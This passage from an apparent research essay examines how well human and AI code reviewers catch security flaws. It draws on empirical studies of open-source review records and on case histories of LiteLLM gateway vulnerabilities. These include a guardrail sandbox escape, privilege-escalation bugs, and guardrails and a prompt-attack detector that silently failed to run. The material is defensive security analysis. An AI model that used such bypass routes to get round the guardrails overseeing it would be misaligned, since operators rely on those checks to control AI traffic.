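That preference makes sense from a maintainer's point of view. Suppose 10 of every 100 pull requests contain a flaw, and an AI reviewer catches 75% of the flaws but also wrongly flags 30% of the clean pull requests. The maintainer receives seven or eight correct warnings and 27 false ones, and may soon stop reading them. The 75% is close to the best models' result on the 265 changes, but the 30% is invented because neither the Airbnb researchers nor Yang and colleagues measured false alarms.

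The best evidence on false alarms comes from ordinary code review, where security is one concern among many. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) tracked AI review tools on public GitHub projects and counted a comment as useful if the developer then acted on it. Precision is the share of a tool's comments that were useful, and recall is the share of developer-fixed problems that the tool had pointed out. In the month to 20 April 2026, the highest precision of any tool was 75.5%, and the highest recall, from a different tool, was 49.9%.

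Developers ignore some good advice, so the researchers also had experts check 150 comments against the code. The experts judged that 60.7% identified real issues. The recall figures probably overstate how well the tools catch security flaws, because a flaw that both the tool and the developer missed doesn't count against the tool. Most of the researchers work for Martian, which runs the benchmark, and two work for companies whose review tools it ranks.

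The size of the change affected the results more than any other factor examined. The tools' combined score for precision and recall was almost 28 points lower on changes of 1,000 lines or more than on changes of up to 50 lines, almost entirely because they caught a smaller share of the problems. This supports rules such as LiteLLM's that a pull request should address only one problem.

Tools that comment more tend to find more problems, but a smaller share of their comments match known ones. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) compares its developers' own review tool with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The developers' tool found 12–20% of the known problems, and 25–38% of its comments matched one. With two of the models they tried, Claude Code found 23–29% of the problems, but only 7–8% of its comments matched. The developers were testing their own product, and a comment that matches no known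 problem isn't necessarily wrong. Zhang and colleagues found 41 concerns that at least three different tools had raised but that were missing from the experts' list for the same code.

An AI reviewer can make useful comments and still miss most bugs, so maintainers who judge it by its comments may overrate it. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 pull requests that had each introduced a known bug, usually one unrelated to security. The best systems, which used models older than the current ones, found about a third of the bugs. Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%, although 78% of its comments were useful.

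A correct warning helps only if someone reads it. In more than half of the roughly 518,000 merged pull requests that Zhang and colleagues collected, nobody commented or changed the code after the AI reviewed it. Many of those reviews may have contained nothing worth acting on, but the public record doesn't show whether anyone read them.

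## What the review records of large open-source projects show

Experiments measure how well people review code that a researcher has prepared. Large open-source projects keep public records of ordinary reviews, showing who read each change, what they wrote about it and whether the author then altered the code. Some archives hold hundreds of thousands of reviews, so they contain many flaws even though these are rare.

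Researchers have to build their own list of the flaws in an archive by combining those that reviewers pointed out in comments with those discovered after reviewers approved the code.

### Tracing a flaw back to its review

*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) did both for Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system for laptops. The project requires a review of every change.

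To find flaws that reviewers had missed, the researchers started with 591 security bugs that the project's bug tracker listed as fixed, and kept the 239 whose fixes had gone through the project's own review system. They then used Git, the program that stores the project's history, to trace each flaw to earlier changes. If a fix deleted or altered a line, that line was probably part of the flaw, so they looked up the change that had last touched it. If a fix only added lines, they did the same for the lines just above and below. After checking the results by hand, they had 374 changes that had contributed to the 239 flaws, and could open the review in which each change had been approved.

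This method works better for flaws caused by a wrong line than for those caused by a missing one. For example, a developer might add a guardrail to two kinds of request and forget a third, and a later fix might add the missing call. The lines next to the new call may be old and harmless, and the change that left the gap may never have touched that file. A person checking by hand can correct the method's result, but only by working out how the gap arose.

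The researchers looked for flaws that reviewers had caught by searching the comments on 404,878 proposed changes for 105 words such as "overflow", "permission" and "exploit". They read the 7,572 comments this search found and kept 516 reviews in which a reviewer had pointed out a flaw, the code looked vulnerable, and the code's author had either admitted the mistake or changed the code.

The true share of flaws that reviewers caught could be far from the 58% (516 of 890) in these records, because the lists of caught and missed flaws are both incomplete and the researchers gathered them in different ways. If the keyword search found only a fifth of the flaws that reviewers caught, the true figure would be 87%. If people have so far discovered only a fifth of the flaws that reviewers missed, it would be 22%. A fifth is plausible for the keyword search, since Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues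 (2023), in *Toward Effective Secure Code Reviews*, tested a similar keyword list on two other projects and found that it picked up only 19–20% of the relevant comments, though they were looking for a wider range of mistakes.

### What reviewers catch

Comments that identify a security flaw are rare. In *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes*, Bosu, Carver and colleagues (2014) identified 413 vulnerable changes among 267,046 review requests from ten open-source projects, or about one in 650. For *Security Defect Detection via Code Review*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2023) collected 432,585 comments from OpenStack, which runs cloud services, and Qt, a toolkit for building graphical applications. They narrowed these to 20,995 with a keyword search and checked those by hand. Only 614 were about security, or roughly one in 700 of the original comments.

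These numbers can't show whether reviewers did badly, because the detection rate depends on how many changes contained flaws. Reviewers who caught a flaw in one of every 650 changes would have a detection rate of 77% if one change in 500 contained a flaw, but only 8% if one in 50 did.

Reviewers may also prevent security flaws without mentioning security. Charoenwet and colleagues looked for coding weaknesses, which are mistakes that can lead to a security flaw, even if no one has worked out how to exploit them. They studied OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and PHP, a programming language for websites. In random samples of 400 comments from each project, 84 OpenSSL comments and 67 PHP comments mentioned a coding weakness, but only four and two explicitly mentioned a vulnerability. A typical reviewer warned, without elaborating, that "bad things will happen" if the program freed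 an object too early.

The study used software to rank all 135,560 comments by how closely their meaning matched each of 40 categories of weakness in a standard catalogue. Researchers read down each ranking until 50 comments in a row were irrelevant. The 6,146 comments they read contained 311 distinct security concerns, covering 35 of the 40 categories. This shows that reviewers can notice many sorts of problem, but not how often they do, because a single comment was enough for a category to count.

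The researchers probably missed most of the concerns in the archive. As a check, they read 400 of the remaining comments from each project, found two more relevant ones in OpenSSL and three in PHP, and considered this insignificant. But at those rates, the about 129,000 comments still unread would include around 725 relevant ones, over twice as many as the researchers had found. Five comments are too few for a precise estimate, but the 311 concerns are best treated as a sample that favours comments worded like the catalogue.

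Reviewers raise different subjects in different projects. In OpenStack and Qt, 39% of the flaws they identified were race conditions, where the timing of two operations makes them interfere with each other. Fewer than 6% concerned improper access. In OpenSSL and PHP, the most common subject was authentication (checking who someone is), with 30 of the 311 concerns. None were about authorisation, perhaps because neither program has many access rules, whereas an AI gateway consists largely of them.

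Charoenwet and colleagues also cite two other studies. A 2023 study by Alfadel and others of packages on npm, the public index of JavaScript software, found, much as earlier work had, that developers can identify some well-known flaws during review, but not very effectively. A 2022 study of developers' own views by Braz and Bacchelli raised the concern that reviewers lack security knowledge and awareness, which is consistent with the experiments.

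Lists of caught flaws can also mislead about who makes mistakes. Bosu and colleagues found that changes by less experienced contributors were 1.8 to 24 times more likely to be vulnerable, although experienced contributors wrote most of the vulnerable changes. But they counted a change as vulnerable only if a reviewer had noticed the problem. If reviewers read newcomers' code more suspiciously, they will catch more of its flaws, and the study will overstate the difference between newcomers and experienced contributors.

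Their finding that larger changes are more likely to be vulnerable is better supported, because researchers who start from missed flaws find the same thing. *Large-Scale Analysis of Modern Code Review Practices and Software Security* (Thompson, 2017) describes an earlier study of the Apache web server in which researchers traced 68 vulnerabilities to the changes that introduced them. On average, those changes added and removed more than twice as many lines as other changes.

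### What happens after a reviewer objects

A flaw that a reviewer notices can still reach users. In OpenSSL and PHP, developers fixed only 37% of reviewers' concerns within the same pull request. They agreed to fix another 14% elsewhere, though Charoenwet and colleagues couldn't always find those fixes. They dismissed 22%, about half because the reviewer was mistaken and the rest because the developers considered the behaviour an acceptable design choice.

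Discussion of 19% of the concerns ended without a resolution, and the projects merged about four in ten of those changes with no sign that anyone had dealt with the problem. These 23 cases make up 7% of all the concerns. In one OpenSSL review, the participants agreed that a concern about checking certificates was valid but couldn't agree on how to fix it, and the project eventually merged the code unchanged.

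Yu and colleagues reported a better result for OpenStack and Qt, where developers resolved 66% of the 539 flaws that reviewers raised. Some of the difference comes from how they defined "resolved". They counted a flaw as resolved if the developer abandoned the change, which is reasonable because the faulty code then never reached anyone. They also accepted a developer's clear statement that another change had fixed the flaw.

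Developers resolved 81% of the flaws for which the reviewer suggested a specific solution, but only 60% of those the reviewer just pointed out. Suggesting a solution may well help, though reviewers also find it easier to suggest one when the flaw is easy to fix. Where developers gave a reason for leaving a flaw alone, the most common was that it wasn't worth fixing at that point (44 of 97 cases), followed by disagreement with the reviewer (33 cases).

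The share of flaws that review removes matters most to users, and it is lower than the share that reviewers detect. If reviewers notice 30% of the flaws and developers fix two-thirds of those, review removes 20%. In a public project, an outsider can still find the unresolved objections by reading the discussion, whereas a maintainer's approval alone wouldn't show them.

### Reviews that caught flaws and reviews that missed them

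Paul and colleagues compared reviews in which someone caught a flaw with reviews in which everyone missed one. Medical researchers call this a case-control study, and use it to compare people who have a disease with similar people who don't. Whether reviewers caught a flaw depended greatly on what kind it was.

| Kind of flaw | Reviews that caught one | Reviews that missed one |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
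| Failure to release a resource properly | 71 | 4 |
| Improper synchronisation | 109 | 13 |
| Improper input validation | 9 | 72 |
| Improper access control | 8 | 58 |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |
| Failure to verify that data are authentic | 0 | 13 |

Paul and colleagues concluded that reviewers tend to catch flaws they can recognise from a few lines of code, and to miss those that require running the program or understanding a larger part of it. This is a concern for gateways, whose most serious flaws often involve access control. The conclusion agrees with the experiments on volunteers and AI reviewers.

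Undiscovered flaws can distort even a comparison like this. Suppose there are two kinds of flaw, with 100 examples of each, and reviewers catch exactly half of both. Security researchers later find 40 of the 50 missed flaws of the first kind, but only 10 of the 50 of the second. Reviewers would then appear to have caught 50 of the 90 known flaws of the first kind (56%) and 50 of the 60 of the second (83%). Outsiders may well look harder for access-control flaws than for synchronisation errors, which would make reviewers' record on access control look worse than it is. But the contrast between 8 to 58 and 109 to 13 is so large that this bias probably explains only part of it.

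The researchers also used a statistical model to test which features of a review went with catching a flaw. They reported the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. An odds ratio is the odds in one situation divided by the odds in another. For changes labelled as bug fixes, compared with other changes, the odds ratio for catching a flaw was 4.55. If reviewers catch 20% of the flaws in other changes, the odds for bug fixes are

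0.25 × 4.55 ≈ 1.14,

which is a chance of 53%. The chance of catching the flaw is therefore about 2.7 times as high, not 4.55 times.

Odds ratios are useful here because they don't depend on how many reviews of each sort the researchers collected. If the keyword search had found twice as many caught flaws, the odds would have doubled for both bug fixes and other changes, and their ratio would still be 4.55. This holds only if the search was equally good at finding caught flaws in both kinds of change.

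Reviewers seemed more likely to catch flaws in code they knew, an effect the experiments couldn't test. The odds of catching a flaw were higher when the reviewer had taken part in a larger share of the file's earlier reviews (odds ratio 1.83), and slightly higher when the author and reviewer had often reviewed each other's work.

Reviewers who had done more reviews overall, however, were less likely to catch a flaw. The odds ratio was only 0.99, but some reviewers had several hundred earlier reviews. Paul and colleagues suggest that busy reviewers may be tired or rushed, or that ordinary reviewing doesn't teach people to spot security flaws. Another possibility is that projects give their most experienced reviewers the hardest changes. The code author's experience made no significant difference.

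The odds of catching a flaw also fell as a change touched more directories (odds ratio 0.76). The number of directories was the strongest predictor in the model, which supports keeping pull requests narrow. But some features that require the same guardrail on every kind of request can't easily be confined to one directory.

Longer reviews caught more flaws, but this may be partly because catching a flaw prolongs the review, since the author then has to write a correction and wait for someone to read it. Reviews with more comments on a file were slightly less likely to catch a flaw, perhaps because a long discussion is a sign of a complicated or contentious change, in which a security problem is easier to overlook.

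### Coverage, participation and the number of reviewers

Because Chromium OS requires review, researchers have to study projects with different habits to learn what happens when people skip it. Thompson and Wagner (2017), in *Code review regression analysis of open source GitHub projects*, drew a random sample of 5,000 from 48,612 GitHub projects that had at least four contributors and some activity between 2012 and 2014. In his dissertation, Thompson analysed 2,881 of them after removing projects that had too few contributors, had no pull requests or didn't appear to be software.

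Thompson counted a pull request as unreviewed if its author merged it and nobody commented. The projects had 464,280 issues (bug reports and requests), too many to read, so he trained a neural network to estimate how many in each project were security bugs. In tests where security bugs were uncommon, its estimates of their share were off by 1.4 percentage points on average. Security bugs made up only about 4.5% of all issues, so an error of that size is sizeable and makes weak relationships harder to detect.

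Projects with more unreviewed pull requests had more security bugs, after controlling for factors such as size, age, popularity and total pull requests. Ten extra unreviewed pull requests were associated with about 1.7% more security bugs and 3% more issues of all kinds. These differences are small, and they may arise because careless projects both skip reviews and write worse code. Thompson's measure of coverage is also lenient, since a pull request counts as reviewed if a second person comments only "looks good".

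Thompson found no relationship between security bugs and participation, whether measured by the number of people commenting or the number of comments on specific lines. But participation was too low in almost every project to test this fairly. In at least three-quarters of the projects, the typical pull request had no comments on specific lines. Thompson describes an earlier study of three large projects in which higher coverage and participation were associated with fewer defects after release, but that study looked at defects in general, not security bugs specifically.

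In *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities*, Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues (2014) examined 159,254 Chromium browser reviews and 667 vulnerabilities found after release. The browser is a separate project from Chromium OS. Surprisingly, files reviewed by more developers were more likely to be vulnerable, even after accounting for file size. Files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had previously helped review vulnerability fixes.

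| What was measured | Researchers | Relationship with security flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage: unreviewed pull requests | Thompson | Ten more went with 1.7% more reported security bugs |
| Participation: comments on specific lines | Thompson | None found |
| Participation: comments on the file | Paul and colleagues | More comments went with slightly lower odds of catching a flaw |
| People: commenters per pull request | Thompson | None found |
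| People: reviewers of a flawed change | Paul and colleagues | None found |
| People: developers who reviewed a file | Meneely and colleagues | More developers went with a higher risk of vulnerability |
| Expertise: reviewers with experience of security fixes | Meneely and colleagues | More experience went with a lower risk |

None of the three found that more reviewers meant fewer security flaws. Thompson suggests that the Chromium result may reflect bystander apathy, in which each reviewer relies on the others. This is the same free-riding problem, but among a handful of named reviewers instead of thousands of users.

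A more innocent explanation is that projects assign more people to riskier code. Suppose 20% of risky changes contain a flaw, compared with 2% of routine ones, and that risky changes get four reviewers while routine ones get one. If each reviewer independently catches 30% of flaws, 4.8% of the risky changes and 1.4% of the routine ones will still have a flaw after review. The code with four reviewers is more than three times as likely to be flawed, even though each reviewer made it safer.

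The Chromium OS study largely avoids this problem because every change in it contained a flaw, so it is a better test of whether extra reviewers help to catch one. If each reviewer has an independent 30% chance of catching a flaw, adding a second reviewer raises the chance of detection from 30% to 51%, an odds ratio of about 2.4. Paul and colleagues found an odds ratio of 1.04 for the number of reviewers, with a p-value of 0.67. Very roughly, this implies a 95% confidence interval of 0.9 to 1.2, which is far below 2.4.

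It wouldn't be safe to conclude that a second reviewer is useless.

 

The count may include people who glanced at one file, and projects may still assign more reviewers to code with the hardest-to-see flaws. But the result fits the less optimistic version of Linus's law, in which reviewers share the same blind spots. Meneely and colleagues' finding about security experience also supports this view, since it suggests that who reviews the code matters more than how many people do.

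### Projects that began reviewing their code

Comparing a project with its own past removes some of the differences between careful and careless projects. Thompson searched GitHub's records from 2015 to mid-2017 for projects whose review coverage changed abruptly. In 102 of them, average coverage rose from 13% to 63%, and in another 42 it rose from 17% to 80%. He compared these projects with 1,576 whose coverage stayed low.

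Thompson concluded that adopting review may reduce security bugs in projects that already have many. In his model, a project with 50 earlier security bugs would have about 21 in the following period if it had moved to moderate review coverage and 34 if it hadn't. But a project with 10 earlier bugs would have about 13 if it had adopted review and 9 if it hadn't. The predictions with and without review are equal at about 29 earlier bugs. The 102 projects averaged 14, so for most of them the model associates adopting review with more reported security bugs.

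Review need not have made their code worse, because people who start reading code carefully may report flaws that were already there. The apparent benefit for the worst projects is also uncertain, because a project may adopt review after an unusually bad period, when its count would have fallen anyway. Thompson found no significant effect on security bugs among the 42 projects with the highest coverage, where one would expect the largest benefit, but 42 projects may be too few to detect an effect.

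### How far the records apply to guardrail projects

When Paul and colleagues studied Chromium OS, it had more than 41 million lines of code and had required code reviews for almost a decade. Few guardrail projects have a comparable codebase or review history. Thompson's sample is closer to the smaller guardrail projects, since its median project was about three years old and had 11 contributors, and Python was the second most common main language. LiteLLM, which has a commercial owner and receives many submissions, resembles neither Chromium OS nor Thompson's sample.

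A project's age matters because people need time to find the flaws that reviewers missed, often years in the case of OpenBSD. A researcher who applied the tracing method to a two-year-old gateway would have a nearly complete record of the flaws reviewers caught but a very incomplete list of the ones they missed. The reviewers would look much better than they were, and their apparent performance would get worse each year as people found more of the old flaws.

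The records are also from a time when people wrote almost all the code. The most recent comments in the data from Charoenwet et al. and Yu et al. date from June 2022, before AI coding agents were submitting pull requests to projects such as LiteLLM. Agents can produce changes faster than maintainers can read them. If busy reviewers miss more flaws, as the Chromium OS figures suggest, the extra volume could lower the share of flaws they catch, even if the agents' code is no worse than a person's.

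Guardrail projects may have an advantage, because reviewers seem to look for the mistakes that matter most to their own product. Reviewers in OpenSSL often raised problems with encryption and secure connections, and those in PHP paid more attention to data types. Someone reviewing a guardrail has an obvious reason to ask whether a request could bypass it. It is much less certain that they would ask this about a change to routing or logging that doesn't mention the guardrail.

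## Case histories of guardrail and gateway flaws that passed review

Reviewers have the most reason to think about security when the change is a guardrail. In early 2026, LiteLLM added a guardrail that runs code written by administrators, and it reached users with two serious flaws. Outside researchers, the maintainers and several vulnerability databases have published enough dates to trace both flaws from release to repair.

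Cases like this show what sort of mistake gets through review, who notices it and how long the repair takes, but they can't establish how often review catches flaws.

### LiteLLM's custom-code guardrail

The custom-code guardrail runs a short program, in a language much like Python, on requests or replies. The server that runs it holds a company's keys, so LiteLLM confines the program to a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to keep it away from the rest of the machine. According to LiteLLM, the program can't load other modules, open files or use any functions except the ones provided.

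The feature came out around the start of February. OSV's *GHSA-wxxx-gvqv-xp7p* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, gives 1.81.8 as the first affected version, and LiteLLM's *v1.81.9* release notes list the feature among seven guardrail updates.

Administrators could submit code in two places. A test function ran it once on sample text, and a production function saved it and applied it to real traffic. The test function first searched the code for forbidden terms, but a skilled user could get around this filter and run any program on the server (CVE-2026-40217). The production function ran the code without the test function's checks (GitLab, *CVE-2026-59821*, 2026).

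Nobody has publicly explained the omission. The developers may have expected strange code in a test function but trusted whatever an administrator saved, or they may have written the filter for one function and forgotten the other. A reviewer could have noticed the omission only by comparing the two functions, since each would look complete on its own.

The published accounts of the flaws don't identify the pull request that added the guardrail, its reviewers, their comments or the tests that came with it, so it may have had a careful review or hardly any.

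### Nine weeks from report to repair

X41 D-Sec, an outside security company, found the test-path flaw on 13 February, probably within about two weeks of the feature's release, according to its report *Guardrail Sandbox Escape in LiteLLM* (2026). LiteLLM acknowledged the report on 18 February and expected to have a fix by the end of the following week.

A day later, a second company, Obsidian Security, working independently of the first, reported the production-path flaw along with two flaws in LiteLLM's permission rules. Obsidian's *Breaking LiteLLM* says its researchers sent the report by email, in line with LiteLLM's policy, and also through Huntr, a website for reporting flaws.

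The maintainers merged their first repair, #22095, on 24 February. It restricted guardrail creation to administrators and removed Python's built-in functions from the sandbox. This quickly addressed the most urgent problem, which was that an ordinary user could exploit one of the permission flaws to reach the production function, but the filter on the test path was still weak.

On 26 February, Obsidian opened a public issue, #22205, to ask whether its email had arrived. It asked again on 1 April, after six weeks without a response. X41 asked about its patch on 20 March and again on 24 March, when its message to LiteLLM's technical contact bounced. The next day X41 brought in distros, a private mailing list that limits how long a report can stay secret before publication. LiteLLM acknowledged the report again on 26 March and on 6 April, when it asked X41 to resubmit it through a form on GitHub.

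X41 published on 8 April, when the mailing list's time limit ran out. It said there was no patch and suggested workarounds. The copy it sent to a public security mailing list omitted the workarounds, and Solar Designer (2026) supplied them in *Re* about a day later.

LiteLLM was also dealing with its supply-chain compromise in March, which may excuse some of these lapses but doesn't explain why nobody answered Obsidian's question in February.

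Publication seems to have sped things up. The maintainers had merged one of the repairs in the 54 days between X41's discovery and its publication, and they merged five more in the next 16 days. Obsidian's reminder on 1 April may also have helped. One of the five, #25818, replaced the filter with RestrictedPython, an existing tool for running Python code with limited powers. The maintainers merged it on 15 April and released it in version 1.83.10 on 22 April, nine weeks after they first acknowledged the flaw. (OSV's entry gives the repaired version as 1.83.11 in one place and 1.83.10 in another.)

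Publishing before the repair was ready also had a downside. Decoy servers recorded 569 requests aimed at the test function between 15 April and 24 May, according to Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to use LiteLLM's Guardrail Tester to Run Code*. Rescorla argued against publishing flaws on the assumption that attackers would rarely rediscover a flaw if its finder kept quiet. That assumption looks doubtful here, since two companies reported closely related flaws in the same new feature within about a week of each other.

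Meanwhile, another outsider, the GitHub user xr843, had proposed a fix in pull request #24455, opened in late March, judging by its number. It would have checked the structure of submitted code before running it. CodSpeed's *security*, a page from a service that measures how changes affect a program's speed, lists the pull request as closed without giving a reason. The maintainers may have preferred RestrictedPython, which would be defensible because they already knew that one check of this general kind had failed. Or xr843 may have withdrawn the pull request.

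Torvalds thought finding a bug was harder than understanding it. Outsiders took a couple of weeks at most to find the flaws in the custom-code guardrail, but the complete repair took more than two months. Another maintainer to answer reports might have shortened that wait, but more outside readers probably wouldn't have.

### Why the severity scores differ

Obsidian treated the production-path flaw as part of CVE-2026-40217 and didn't request a separate CVE number. The flaw didn't get its own until 8 July, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-59821* (2026). That was 134 days after the maintainers merged #22095.

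The maintainers' advisory, reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3478* (2026), scores the production-path flaw 2.1, or low, on CVSS, the usual 0-to-10 severity scale. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-59821* scores it 7.2 and rates it important. A company that promptly repairs only its most serious flaws would handle this one very differently depending on which score it used.

Much of the gap comes from the ratings for possible harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The maintainers rated all three as low. Red Hat rated them as high, because someone who can run any code inside the gateway has full control of it and can read every secret it holds. GitLab used the same version of the scale as Red Hat and gave the same ratings for everything except harm, which it rated as low. The difference between GitLab's score of 4.7 and Red Hat's 7.2 therefore comes entirely from the harm ratings.

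The rest of the gap, from 4.7 down to 2.1, arises because the maintainers used a newer version of the scale and included an extra condition in their rating. They said an attack requires both high privileges and some special circumstance in the installation. The advisory mentions one such circumstance. If the operator never set a master key, the gateway might treat any caller as an administrator.

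If the maintainers meant that condition, they seem to have discounted the flaw twice, even though neither an administrator nor a stranger would need both administrator privileges and a gateway without a master key. An administrator could exploit the flaw on any affected gateway, with or without a master key. A stranger might need no privileges if the gateway has no master key.

There is still a reasonable case for a low score. Obsidian points out that LiteLLM's administrators can already start programs on the server through another feature, by design, so one more way adds little to their power. That argument is weaker because, until April, another flaw Obsidian reported let some users make themselves administrators.

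Red Hat's score is also more consistent with GitHub's advisory for the test-path flaw. That advisory rates the harm as high in all three respects and gives a score of 7.5, on the same version of the scale that the maintainers used to reach 2.1. Both flaws let an administrator run any code inside the gateway, and it is hard to see why that should be much less harmful on the production path.

The advisories can also mislead users about which versions are safe. The July advisory for CVE-2026-59821 recommends upgrading to 1.82.0 or later, but OSV lists 1.82.0 among the 27 versions affected by CVE-2026-40217. A user who followed the advisory could install a gateway whose sandbox X41 had already broken.

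### Permission and sign-in flaws

Obsidian's other two flaws were simpler. An ordinary user could create a key with wider access than their own account had (CVE-2026-47101), and users allowed to edit their own account could make themselves administrators (CVE-2026-47102).

LiteLLM first checks whether a caller may use a function. The function can then check whether the caller may make the particular change requested. Some sensitive functions skipped this second check, a mistake Obsidian describes as every layer assuming that "someone earlier already checked". They relied on the first check, which could itself be wrong.

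A reviewer who reads one of these functions by itself has little reason to object, because a check exists elsewhere. One of the AI models tested on Airbnb's code was similarly misled, and reviewers of Chromium OS also tended to miss access-control flaws.

The maintainers repaired the permission flaws and the sandbox over the same two months:

| Pull request | Merged in 2026 | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
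| #22095 | 24 February | Let only administrators create guardrails, and tightened the sandbox |
| #25445 | 9 April | Stopped ordinary users from widening a key's access |
| #25541 | 10 April | Stopped users from changing their own role |
| #25818 | 15 April | Replaced the filter on guardrail code with RestrictedPython |
| #26492 and #26493 | 24 April | Closed the remaining ways to widen a key's access |

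Fixing CVE-2026-47101 took three pull requests because several functions could write the same setting and none of them checked it properly. After the maintainers merged #25445, some of those functions stayed unfixed for another 15 days. The full set of fixes came out in version 1.83.14 on 25 April, 65 days after Obsidian's report.

These incomplete repairs may be better evidence about review than the original flaws. Whoever approved #25445 already knew what kind of mistake to look for, yet variants of it remained elsewhere in the code. Braz and colleagues' volunteers had a similar advantage on their second reading, and many still missed the flaw. The comparison isn't exact, because the maintainers may have known that #25445 was incomplete and merged it to close the worst gap first. A test of every function able to write the setting would have exposed the remaining variants.

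The permission flaws might have had no CVE numbers if Obsidian hadn't persisted. It asked LiteLLM for them on 6 May, saw no update, and on 20 May asked VulnCheck, a company that can assign the numbers itself.

Other outsiders were finding similar mistakes. In an earlier notice, *Security Update*, Dholakia and Jaffer described three more flaws that LiteLLM had fixed by version 1.83.0. The AI security company Lakera found that any signed-in user could change the gateway's settings (CVE-2026-35029), again because a check on the caller's role was missing. Veria Labs, which LiteLLM had hired to audit its code after the March compromise, found that the gateway could mistake one signed-in user for another (CVE-2026-35030). The maintainers rated this flaw critical, although it affected only gateways with an optional sign-in method switched on.

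In the third case, LiteLLM stored passwords in a weakly protected form, sometimes as plain text, and could reveal the stored values to other signed-in users. A GitHub user named hamzayevmaqsud had reported the weak protection in public issue #15484, which dates to before January 2026, judging by its number. The maintainers fixed the problem only after two researchers at the company iO Digital showed how the weaknesses could be combined to take over accounts.

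Public review found the weak password storage, but users didn't benefit for months. The maintainers may have judged that the weakness mattered little by itself. Developers in OpenStack and Qt often made similar judgments when they left a reviewer's objection for later. The weakness became urgent only in combination with a flaw elsewhere in the program, and the person who reported the weakness may not have known about that flaw.

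The flaw in LiteLLM's key checking, CVE-2026-42208, is more surprising because it was a SQL injection, the textbook mistake that most of Braz and colleagues' volunteers found without a warning. It was also in some of the gateway's most sensitive code, and an attacker could exploit it without a valid key. *Security Update*, Dholakia and Jaffer's notice about the flaw, lists versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 as affected. That range includes 1.83.0, the version that fixed the flaws found by Lakera, Veria Labs and iO Digital.

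One such case doesn't show that LiteLLM's reviewers are worse than the volunteers, about a third of whom missed the planted flaw. The LiteLLM flaw may also have been harder to see.

### Guardrails that silently did not run

LiteLLM's public record contains at least two cases where guardrails didn't run when they should have. Contributors handled both as bugs rather than through security advisories.

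In LiteLLM, an operator can attach a guardrail to a particular model. The gateway applied such a guardrail to streamed replies but skipped it for replies sent all at once, unless the request itself named the guardrail. michelligabriele (2026), in *fix(proxy): model-level guardrails not executing for non-streaming post_call*, fixed this by copying the missing step from the streaming path to the non-streaming one, which added five lines to the gateway's code.

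Someone had reported the problem in issue #18363, whose number also dates it to before January 2026. An earlier repair, #18895, had covered only the scan that runs before the gateway calls the model. Like the repairs for the sandbox and for CVE-2026-47101, it was incomplete because the developers had fixed one path and left a similar one alone.

Greptile, an AI reviewer, rated its confidence in michelligabriele's repair at four out of five and suggested two small improvements, neither of which affected whether the guardrail ran. The contributor added ten tests. Dholakia merged the change on 18 March, two days after it was opened, when 36 of 39 automated checks had passed. Nobody asked in a written comment whether any other path had the same gap.

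The second example is LiteLLM's built-in detector of prompt attacks. Operators could switch on an extra check in which a model judges whether a request is an attack, but the gateway never ran it. The gateway called that step only for programs classed as guardrails, and the developers had classed the detector as a logging tool. On 22 March, xr843 (2026) proposed a repair in *fix(security): fix prompt injection detection*. The pull request also addressed a fault in the detector that could freeze the server for 60 to 90 seconds when a request was very long.

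Greptile's AI review of this repair was more valuable. It warned that the change would let some requests switch off the whole detector, which they couldn't do before. It also objected that operators who had enabled the extra check would start paying for it. The review caught a new guardrail bypass in a pull request meant to improve security, and because the change was still open, no advisory will record the catch.

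The warning may also have slowed the repair. Greptile scored the pull request three out of five, and under LiteLLM's checklist, contributors should get at least four before requesting a maintainer's review. xr843 had already replaced an earlier version of the repair because the main code had since gained 267 commits (recorded sets of changes). A contributor who takes a week to answer objections on a project this busy may have to redo part of the work.

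Smaller fixes of this kind are easy to miss in release notes. LiteLLM announced the custom-code guardrail in its notes for 1.81.9, which also list a fix for an external guardrail that let requests through when it failed. Another fix makes the gateway enforce tool permissions when people sign in by a particular method. Neither entry mentions an advisory, though some of these faults may have been harmless in practice.

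Even the maintainers don't always know how long such a flaw lasted. LiteLLM's report on the credentials that appeared in guardrail logs in March lists the duration as unknown.

### Comparing the cases

Guardrails AI had a comparable flaw two years earlier (CVE-2024-45858), in which opening a malicious file could run code on the user's computer. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Guardrails-Ai package* gives the affected versions as 0.2.9 up to 0.5.10. It also lists a 2026 advisory for a flaw in how the framework installs validators, which could run an untrusted script unchecked. Like LiteLLM's custom-code guardrail, both features accepted outside material that could contain code, and the developers had not protected the machine well enough from that code.

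In the table of cases, "Not identified" means that the disclosures and advisories don't identify the change that introduced the flaw, so readers can't use them to determine how that change was reviewed. "Not given" means that they omit the finder's name or the dates needed to calculate the delay.

| Flaw | Time in the code | Recorded review | Finder | Time to complete fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM: weak sandbox, test path (CVE-2026-40217) | 1.81.8 until 1.83.10 | Not identified | X41 D-Sec | 63 days from acknowledgement to release |
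| LiteLLM: missing checks, production path (CVE-2026-59821) | Until 1.82.0 | Not identified | Obsidian Security | 5 days to the first repair; sandbox replaced after 55 |
| LiteLLM: keys with too much access (CVE-2026-47101) | Until 1.83.14 | Not identified | Obsidian Security | 65 days from report to release |
| LiteLLM: users could promote themselves (CVE-2026-47102) | Until 1.83.10 | Not identified | Obsidian Security | 62 days from report to release |
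| LiteLLM: any user could change settings (CVE-2026-35029) | Until 1.83.0 | Not identified | Lakera | Not given |
| LiteLLM: confusion between signed-in users (CVE-2026-35030) | Until 1.83.0 | Not identified | Veria Labs | Not given |
| LiteLLM: exposed passwords | Until 1.83.0 | Not identified | A GitHub user, then iO Digital | Months after the first public issue |
| LiteLLM: SQL injection in key checking (CVE-2026-42208) | 1.81.16 until 1.83.7 | Not identified | A researcher in the reward programme | Not given |
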